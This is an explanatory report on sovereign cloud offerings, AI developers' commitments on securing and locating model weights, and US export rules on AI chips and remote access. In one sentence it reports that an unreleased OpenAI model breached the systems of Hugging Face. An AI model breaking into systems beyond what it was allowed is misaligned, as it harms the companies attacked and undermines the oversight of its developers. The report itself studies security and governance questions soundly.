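US providers have responded to European worries about the reach of US law by offering "sovereign" clouds, which change who operates the service as well as where it runs. The term covers quite different arrangements.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other regions and has its own accounts and billing. People living in the EU operate it through German companies set up for the purpose. This should make accidental transfers less likely and give American engineers fewer ways to access data. But Amazon still owns those companies, so a US court might find that the data remains under its control. Local managers could resist an American order, but it is uncertain how such a conflict would end.

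Google has gone further in France, where a separate company, S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, owns one version of Google's cloud. In December 2025 S3NS qualified under SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard for sensitive data. The standard limits non-European ownership and requires protection against foreign laws, and a SOC 2 audit tests neither. S3NS runs Google's software, so its customers still depend on S3NS to inspect Google's updates well enough to notice a hidden way of extracting data.

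Microsoft announced several options in June 2025. Customers can run some of its software in their own buildings, or use clouds that local partners operate, such as France's Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own. For its ordinary European data centres, Microsoft promised that staff living in Europe would approve and watch any remote access by engineers outside Europe, and that a tamper-evident log would record it.

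That log would make it hard to alter the record of a session afterwards, but noticing misuse during the session depends on the people watching. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar system for the US Defense Department, with American "digital escorts" supervising engineers in China. It found that the escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for that work. European supervisors may be better qualified, but a customer would need to know how they are trained and whether they can refuse a request they don't understand.

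For a customer mainly worried about US legal demands, ownership and control of the keys probably matter more than any of these logging arrangements. S3NS and Bleu offer more protection against such demands than a separate Amazon subsidiary does. Running the software in the customer's own building may offer even more, but the customer then takes over much of the provider's work, including keeping complete logs.

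## Promises by AI developers about where model weights are kept

AI developers publish documents describing how they protect their model weights, which are their most valuable data. These documents are mostly about preventing theft and rarely mention where the weights are kept. But several of the promises depend on the developer knowing where the weights are, because it can't encrypt, guard or delete a copy it has lost track of.

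### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary in these promises comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur with about $1,000 and a few days, Level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and Level 5 a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 skilled people, $1 billion and several years. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at the weights.

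One of the report's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and let fewer people access them. A thief needs only one copy, so every extra site adds risk. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 20 sites and about 3% with three. Real sites share software and staff, so their risks are not independent, and closing some would probably help less than this. However, a developer with millions of customers has a commercial reason to run its model in many data centres.

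RAND's recommendation to centralise copies of model weights assumes some kind of inventory, because a developer has to find the copies first. But RAND offered its concrete measures as guidance, not a compliance regime. A developer that cites "level 3" is describing the attackers it hopes to stop, and the label alone doesn't show that anyone has counted the copies.

### The register in the EU code

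The European Union has gone further and asked for a register. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out these measures for weights that are not publicly available:

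- The developer keeps "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".
- It controls access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and keeps the keys on a TPM.
- It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep them permanently.
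- It protects the weights during use with confidential computing "as appropriate", in attested TEEs.
- It limits physical access to data centres to the staff who need it, and regularly inspects the sites.

The inspections are meant to find "unauthorized personnel or devices", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Inspectors could find a memory interposer of the kind used in TEE.fail if they open the servers and know what to look for.

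A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The register's objective is accountability for every stored copy, so a substitute would still have to track copies. The words "as appropriate" allow more discretion, so a developer could sign the code and still run its models without confidential computing.

The obligations last until the developer makes the weights publicly downloadable or securely deletes them, though a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy. The obligations don't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

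The register is internal, so the public and the developer's customers don't see it, but signatories must describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could presumably ask for the register, but it would still need a way to check that the register was complete.

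The wording covers "all devices and locations", with no exception for rented machines or for data centres outside Europe. A developer that rents storage may know only the region its provider reports, so its register could be no more precise than that.

### What the three developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound bandwidth. The policy doesn't name any storage sites, limit the number of copies or mention a register.

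The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for some more dangerous models, such as those that can automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. The first version of the policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

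The main evidence is a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, which must describe the security measures in place and how well they work. Anthropic can redact the public version, but it shares the full version with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously. An outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. Anthropic also promises in the policy that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but this review doesn't assess whether the weights are secure.

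Anthropic publishes separate security goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In the goals dated 19 October 2026, it plans to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It had just added the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own and renting more bare-metal servers. It also aims to have central records of all critical AI development activity by January 2027. If those records include every copy of the weights, they could serve as a history of where the weights have been.

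An Anthropic research project has produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model, but it would not detect a stolen copy running elsewhere. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a candidate project for early 2026 that would have studied whether confidential computing could cover the entire process of developing a model. Of the ideas on the list, this one bears most directly on exclusivity, but Anthropic chose two others and never started it.

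OpenAI is more specific about individual controls. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the EU code and California law, says that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access in detail and requires more than one person to approve access. Models run in isolated environments with outbound traffic restricted by default. Access controls and inspections protect the buildings. The framework mentions neither a register nor confidential computing, but it says its list of controls is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may have both.

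To support these claims, OpenAI cites penetration tests (attempted break-ins by hired specialists), a SOC 2 Type II audit and ISO 27001 certification. The framework doesn't say whether the auditors tested the controls on copying and storing weights.

OpenAI also has an older, voluntary document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives a board committee oversight of decisions about safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

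Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies most directly on RAND's security levels. For models that could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers.

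According to a footnote, Google is adopting RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. Google therefore hasn't committed to RAND's specific rules on storing weights, even when it cites a RAND level. The framework also lets Google accept a lower level of security if Google judges it adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher standard for misuse but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

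None of the three frameworks specifies the country or building where weights are kept, or the number of copies. This secrecy is partly justified, because a list of sites would help a thief choose a target. But a company could give the list to a regulator or auditor in confidence, and none of the frameworks includes a commitment to do so.

### California's disclosure duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these documents legally enforceable. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must include a description of the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer that fails to follow its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

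The law doesn't require a register or restrict where weights may be kept. A developer could comply by stating in its framework only that it encrypts its weights and restricts access, without knowing how many copies it has. It may also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. The duties fall on the developer, so they also apply to weights on rented machines or in other countries.

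Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. But the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a model and ran it secretly, the developer might have no duty to report the theft. In its June 2026 proposals for national legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggests a broader definition that would include unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights even if no further harm followed. That definition would be more useful for tracking copies, provided the developer noticed the theft.

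### Weights on other companies' machines

A developer that promises to protect its weights must also protect them on the machines it rents. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay was published and discussed.

The dispute is about an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which promised strong protection against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams". It also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Anthropic's models. Habryka argued that a team at one of them, with support from a senior executive, would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and that Anthropic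 was breaking its promise if it couldn't protect its models against such a team.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He later pointed to a change in May 2025 that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario was out of scope.

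Much then depended on the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider, which was someone who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that could include many people at a cloud provider. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. He thought most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had it.

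Habryka's reading seems more natural, since a company's promise to protect against corporate spies would usually be understood to include spies at its suppliers. But this doesn't establish that Anthropic's weights were insecure. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Cloud providers also design their systems to keep their own staff out. NCC Group reviewed the architecture of AWS's Nitro System and found no gap that would give an employee access to customers' data. This is good evidence of protection against a curious technician, but a design review doesn't show how the hardware would withstand a well-equipped team with an executive's backing.

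Outsiders can't settle the question, because the evidence is in confidential contracts and security reviews. Anthropic's current policy no longer lists the attackers it covers, which avoids the ambiguity without resolving it. The policy makes one official responsible for checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's sets separate rules for weights hosted by another company. Google can avoid the issue by running its models in its own data centres.

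### Weights in other countries

Developers increasingly want computing power abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi with partners including the Emirati company G42. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. An attack could put a data centre out of service without anyone stealing the weights, but damage and evacuation would make it harder to account for the machines and disks inside.

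A foreign site also exposes the weights to the host government, which can compel local staff to cooperate and may control who guards or enters the building. If the developer kept the decryption keys in its home country and released them only to attested machines, disks seized from the site would be unreadable. This would offer much less protection if the host government tampered with the running machines.

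To be useful here, a register should record the country, who owns the building and who controls access to it. A model running in one well-guarded room of a data centre in a friendly foreign country could be less exposed than the same model running in ten domestic data centres. The EU code's wording doesn't call for details of ownership or access. Whether US export rules allow the weights to be kept abroad is a separate question.

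### Does a register plus encryption prove location?

If a register lists every copy of the weights, every copy is encrypted, and the keys work only at approved sites, then nobody can use the weights anywhere else. A verifier would have to confirm all three conditions before treating the register and encryption as proof, and each condition can fail without leaving any sign in the register.

Someone may have taken a readable copy of the weights before the official copies were encrypted. Encryption would not protect that copy, so the verifier would also need records going back to the start of training.

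The keys may also leak, though keeping them on a TPM, as specified in the EU code, makes this harder. If a key does leak, every encrypted copy it opens becomes readable, including old backups that nobody thought needed guarding. The register would not show that this had happened.

Finally, the register may omit a copy. A long training run saves many checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let the run resume after a failure. A developer that saved one every four hours for 90 days, and kept them all, would have 540. The early ones would be worth little, but the last few would be nearly as good as the finished model. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being left out of the register, the chance that at least one was missing would be about 42%.

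Software that registers each file when saving it would make fewer mistakes, but it would miss copies made with other tools. Searching the company's storage for stray copies would help, but not if the search relied on matching hashes. Engineers often convert weights to a more compact number format to reduce the cost of running them, and the converted file has a different hash.

An auditor can check the register's accuracy by picking entries and confirming that the copies exist. The auditor can also pick storage devices and look for weights that aren't in the register, which gives some evidence of whether it is complete. Completeness matters more for exclusivity, but the auditor can pick only from devices they know about, which would not include an engineer's personal drive or a server that the company had deliberately hidden.

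### The reply that commitments only need to reduce risk

Developers can reply that they never promised to prove anything about location. Their commitments are meant to make theft less likely, and they don't have to be perfect to do that. Karnofsky made a version of this argument to Habryka, saying that for models at the capability level they were discussing, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain the threat.

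A register of where model weights are stored is useful even if it can't be proved complete. Compiling one will probably turn up forgotten copies, and deleting them leaves fewer for a thief to find. Encryption protects the data on a lost disk even if the developer can't account for every other disk. A company that delayed these measures until it could prove the weights were stored nowhere else would be less secure.

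The reply works less well for a regulator or treaty partner who needs to know how many copies exist, because a developer that wants to hide a copy will not enter it in the register, even if the register reduces the risk of theft. A small remaining risk of theft also matters more for weights than for a password, which the company can change. Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so one theft can undo years of good security.

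A promise to "reduce risk" is also hard to check, because almost any security measure reduces risk to some extent. By contrast, a promise to keep the weights in four named buildings is false if someone finds them in a fifth. A developer that promises only to reduce risk should therefore give outsiders some evidence of how much its measures achieve, and so far they have seen little. The published assessments discussed here are critiques of the companies' documents, not inspections of their systems, and none reports an independent count of a developer's copies of the weights.

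Developers could provide better evidence without revealing where they store the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the site AI Lab Watch, calls for transparent external audits, or at least for test results such as "we got competent red-teamers to try attack X and they failed". Such a result would be informative because the attack would be more likely to succeed against a poorly protected company. A developer could also test its register of weight locations. An outside team would place a few marked dummy weight files around the developer's systems without telling the staff who maintain the register, and the developer would publish how many of the files the staff found.

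## US export rules that depend on where computing happens

US export controls partly determine whether a developer may keep model weights in another country, or whether a cloud company may rent out AI chips there. The controls still apply to American technology after it leaves the United States. A company may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export a chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country.

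Whether a licence is needed can depend on where a chip is, where weights are, who owns the customer, or who uses the chip over a network. Since January 2025, the rules have come to depend less on the location of chips and weights and more on ownership and use, which no location test can establish.

The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the January 2025 rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran. Below, "restricted countries" refers to them.

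### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule put the United States and 18 close allies in a first tier, the restricted countries in a third, and the rest of the world in a second. Each second-tier country had a cap on the total computing power of the advanced chips it could import over a set period.

BIS measured the quota in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to Perkins Coie, the quota was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and a country could double it through an agreement with the US government. To apply the quota, BIS would have had to know which country each large shipment ended up in.

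Large cloud companies could apply for an authorisation covering many data centres at once. A company from a first-tier country had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. A company with the equivalent of a million GPUs could therefore have had up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Checking that share requires an accurate worldwide total as well as a count in Malaysia, because a company could hide a breach of the cap by overstating its total.

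Smaller buyers had a simpler route that relied mostly on their own statements. According to a summary on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' notes, the final recipient had to sign a certificate, and BIS had to be told when the yearly limit was reached. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 high-end GPUs, required advance notice.

The rule also created the first US export category for model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and licensing depended on the destination country and the location of the recipient's headquarters. A regulator could have confirmed that weights were in an approved country, but could not have ruled out that someone had sent another copy to a restricted one.

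None of this was ever tested. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the rule. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal, which also removed the category for model weights, came only in November 2026.

A US developer that wants to store its weights in Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't need a weight-specific licence, although general restrictions on dealing with particular people and companies still apply. The chips in the same building do need a licence, because the United Arab Emirates is in another group of countries for which BIS requires one. The export rules currently give regulators much more reason to ask about the location of GPUs than of weights.

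### H200 sales to China

On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on some sales to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change covered Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, and equivalent or weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States.

The application names China or Macau as the destination, but BIS also has to know which chips are being shipped and who will use them. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and the buyer has to show that it has adequate security procedures. The laboratory test would also be a convenient time to record each chip's identity for later checks, though that record can't show where the chip goes after delivery.

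### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips for a subsidiary in another country. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a new part of the regulations. The decision not to enforce the rule left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a restricted country, wherever the company itself is located. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send a GPU to a Chinese company's office in Malaysia, even if the GPU then stays in Malaysia.

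The BIS guidance covered the supply of chips to Chinese-owned companies, so an exporter has to find out from corporate records who owns the company it is supplying. The guidance didn't address companies that rent someone else's chips. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using chips they already had.

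### Remote access before November 2026

For years, renting computing power was largely outside US export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly considered that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if the foreigner couldn't download the software and received no controlled technology.

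A Chinese developer that could not legally import a GPU could often rent the same GPU in another country and train a model on it.

Lawyers disagree with BIS about how far that freedom went. The November rule includes statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these statements "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may still have to defend contracts it signed years ago.

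### The new control on remote access

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the company doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a restricted country. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so using a reseller doesn't avoid the requirement. BIS will review applications case by case.

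(The text refers to "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. The technical scope is advanced chips and the equipment containing them, not only machines that run some future superintelligent system.)

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. If 790 million TPP is about 50,000 high-end GPUs, each GPU has a TPP of about 15,800, and the limit is about 760 GPUs, or 95 eight-GPU servers. That is small for a commercial data centre but far more than a university group or a small start-up would normally rent. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

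TPP measures how fast chips are, not how long someone uses them. A bill for 540,000 GPU-hours could mean 750 GPUs running for a 30-day month, just under the limit, or 1,500 running for half the month, well over it. If BIS counts the chips available to a customer at one time, as the unit suggests, a monthly invoice won't show whether the customer stayed under the limit, and the operator will need records of which machines each customer had and when.

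The limit applies both within one site and across "linked data centres", which are facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator can't stay under the limit by giving a customer 500 GPUs in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve customers from restricted countries.

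BIS's explanation is less clear about whether to add together the computing power that different customers rent. It refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 GPUs in the same building, neither reaches 12 million TPP, but together they do. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show each user, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer or social media company can rent any amount of computing power for these systems, so the operator has to know what these customers are using the chips for as well as who they are.

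The control also applies after delivery. Suppose a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese-owned customer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export and the chips have not moved.

Whether a GPU is in the United States or abroad still matters, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. BIS says it is aimed at overseas data centres. A GPU that has never left Virginia seems to be outside this control, even if a Chinese company rents it.

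### The five added countries

The rule's second part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS gives the risk of diversion as the reason. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A shipment to an American cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs no licence under this part, while the same shipment to a Malaysian-owned data centre there does. The exemption doesn't appear to cover the remote-access control, so an American company that rented those chips to a Chinese developer could still need a licence.

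BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion and did not show that new licences would work better than enforcing the old rules. This is a fair criticism of how BIS justified the list. The smuggling cases described earlier give BIS some reason to worry about Southeast Asia, but not about Brazil.

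The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip they make for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls. Here too, the outcome depends on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

### What a data centre has to find out

BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries. These checks are broader than the test for a licence. For example, a Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder may have neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in China, but a data centre operator is still supposed to identify the shareholder and consider what the stake means.

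Operators were already doing some of this. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) describes data centres as on the front lines of national security law, with a duty to assess risks in exchange for access to controlled technology. The November rule is much more specific about what to assess.

How thoroughly an operator must check a customer depends on the meaning of "knowledge". In US export regulations, it includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to check. An operator probably has knowledge in this sense if it accepts a signed statement of ownership even though the customer's engineers all log in from Shanghai and a Chinese company pays the bills. It has a much better defence if it investigated seriously and was deceived.

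The law makes an operator liable for what it knew or chose not to learn, but doesn't require it to prove that no restricted company has access. An operator can therefore meet its legal duty with evidence that would not convince a suspicious verifier.

### Dates

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register. According to Morrison Foerster, the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

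A data centre that was already supplying a significant volume of computing power to companies from restricted countries has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions". BIS says the operator must "obtain" the licence by then, so a pending application may not be enough.

BIS will have to process these applications under a rule it did not write. Its press release (BIS, 2026) describes the text as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The rule is still binding, but its authorship may help explain why some of the counting rules are hard to interpret.

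### A Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia

A hypothetical Malaysian company legally imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 and has kept them in its data centre in Johor ever since. In December 2026, a software company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model. The software company's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

A landmark server in Singapore pings all 2,000 GPUs. Each GPU signs its reply with its own key, the replies arrive quickly, and inspectors confirm the result in person. Together, these checks provide very strong evidence of where the GPUs are.

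The rental still needs a licence because the customer's ultimate parent is in China and the 1,000 GPUs, at 15,800 TPP each, total 15.8 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million. If the data centre's operator knows these facts and goes ahead without a licence, it breaks the rule even though every chip is in its approved place.

Small changes to the contract alter the answer while the pings stay the same:

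- If the customer rents 500 GPUs, the total is 7.9 million TPP and the remote-access control doesn't apply, unless the customer has more at a linked site or BIS counts other Chinese customers with it.
- If it uses all 1,000 to recommend products in an online shop, the exemption applies.
- If its parent is in Tokyo, the control doesn't apply at any volume.
- If a Malaysian reseller rents the GPUs and passes the access on to the Shanghai company, the data centre needs a licence as soon as it has knowledge of the arrangement.
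- If the contract began in October 2026, the data centre has until 17 February to obtain a licence.

The address a customer connects from doesn't show whether the restriction applies, either. If its engineers were all in Singapore, network records would show only Singaporean connections to a building in Malaysia. The restriction comes from the parent company, which a timing test can't detect. Conversely, an employee of a Japanese company could connect from a hotel in Beijing without making the employer a Chinese company.

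Location evidence rules out one kind of violation by showing that the data centre hasn't sold the GPUs to a smuggler. BIS would want to know that before granting a licence. But ping results don't prove that renting out the GPUs is legal, because that depends on who the customer is.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical device, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

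The bill's original text doesn't specify how accurate the location must be or what method to use. Signed pings would presumably qualify, and a much weaker system in which the operator types in a location might too, if the department accepted it. The bill's value as evidence would therefore depend mostly on the regulations that follow. Six months is too short to design and manufacture a new chip, so the first systems would almost certainly use software or existing chip features.

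Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was not at its declared location or had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. The department would have a year to study stronger mechanisms, and any it chose would become mandatory within two years of the study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Supporters have since looked to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. It had not become law by early December, so exporters do not yet have any duties under it.

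### Arguments over a location mandate

The first argument for a mandate is that voluntary schemes are weak. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States, and Nvidia can change it at any time. A law would cover other manufacturers and other kinds of buyer, including resellers that don't call themselves cloud companies. It would also make a missing reply worth investigating, because every exported chip would have to report. When only some chips report, missing replies are normal.

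However, checking GPUs at scale could produce many false alarms. If a million exported GPUs each had to pass a weekly check, and 0.1% failed because of repairs or network faults, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a week. It already has too few people to follow up its existing leads. Automatic retries would remove many of these alarms, and a sensible rule would let operators explain planned shutdowns. But a mandate without money for investigators could still leave many alerts unanswered.

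Chip companies worry more about security and sales. The security objections described earlier are weaker against a simple signed reply. The companies' fear that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware is harder to dismiss. A legal requirement might be easier to explain to customers than a company's own decision to monitor them, but it would also confirm that the US government wanted the information.

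Host countries have mixed interests. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told operators to follow the American rules, but he has also asked Washington what they mean for licences and for services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). The Johor company would face much the same uncertainty.

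Johari complains mainly that Malaysia can't enforce rules about chips it can't trace. He told parliament that officials had no full record of who was importing them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He wants the United States to supply a list of importers, which Malaysia could use to track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia has also told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed and six related companies.

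This is a host country's best argument for location checks, but it holds only if the US government shares the results. If only Nvidia and BIS received them, Malaysia would have American monitoring on its territory and still not know where the chips were.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been firmer about ownership. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted American conditions on chips that American companies make in Malaysia, but rejected any that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Those conditions concern manufacturing rather than GPU rental, but his position suggests that Malaysia would find it easier to help count chips than to screen out Chinese customers.

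Location mandates seem worth having against smuggling, where the dispute is over where a chip went, but they do little about remote access. The two problems are connected because if the November rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent GPUs legally, smuggled ones become more valuable to them, and systems that can detect a chip leaving Malaysia become more useful.

### Evidence for each duty

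A cloud provider can already supply some evidence for every fact on which these rules depend, but its quality varies a great deal.

| Legal duty | Fact that matters | Evidence a provider can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for a destination, including the five added countries | Where the chip is | Shipping records, attested chip identity, signed timing tests, inspections | Chips in storage don't reply, and someone may have extracted a key |
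| Exemption for American companies in the five countries | Who ultimately owns the recipient | Corporate filings and the exporter's reports | The recipient may be buying for somebody else |
| Licence for sales to companies from restricted countries | Who ultimately owns the buyer | Company registers, ownership declarations, bank details | Shell companies and false declarations |
| Licence for remote access | Who uses the chips, and how many | Contracts, payment records, login records, logs of machines assigned to each customer | Resellers and borrowed accounts |
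| Exemption for recommender systems | What the chips are doing | The customer's declaration, or attestation of its software | The provider may be unable to see the work |
| H200-class sales to China | Which chip it is and who will use it | Laboratory tests, the buyer's security procedures | Little control after delivery |
| Chip Security Act, if it passes | Where the chip is, and whether anyone has tampered with it | Signed timing tests and tampering reports | The department hasn't set a standard of accuracy |
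| AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights (repealed) | Where every copy of the weights is | A register of copies and encryption records | It can't rule out an unrecorded copy |

Confidential computing makes the recommender exemption hard to check, because a provider whose service prevents its own staff from reading a customer's work can't easily tell a shopping recommender from a language model in training. The customer could let the provider check an attested hash of the program and publish or disclose the source code behind it. That would be good evidence if the program could only make recommendations, but many training programs will train whatever model the user supplies.

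Resale is probably the hardest case for the provider in Johor. It can identify the reseller, count the GPUs and keep full records of its own contract, but the users' names are in the reseller's files. The provider could use the contract to secure a right to inspect those files, require the reseller to name every large customer, and switch off access if the reseller refuses. If the reseller has invented the customers, the provider's records will be wrong even if they are complete.
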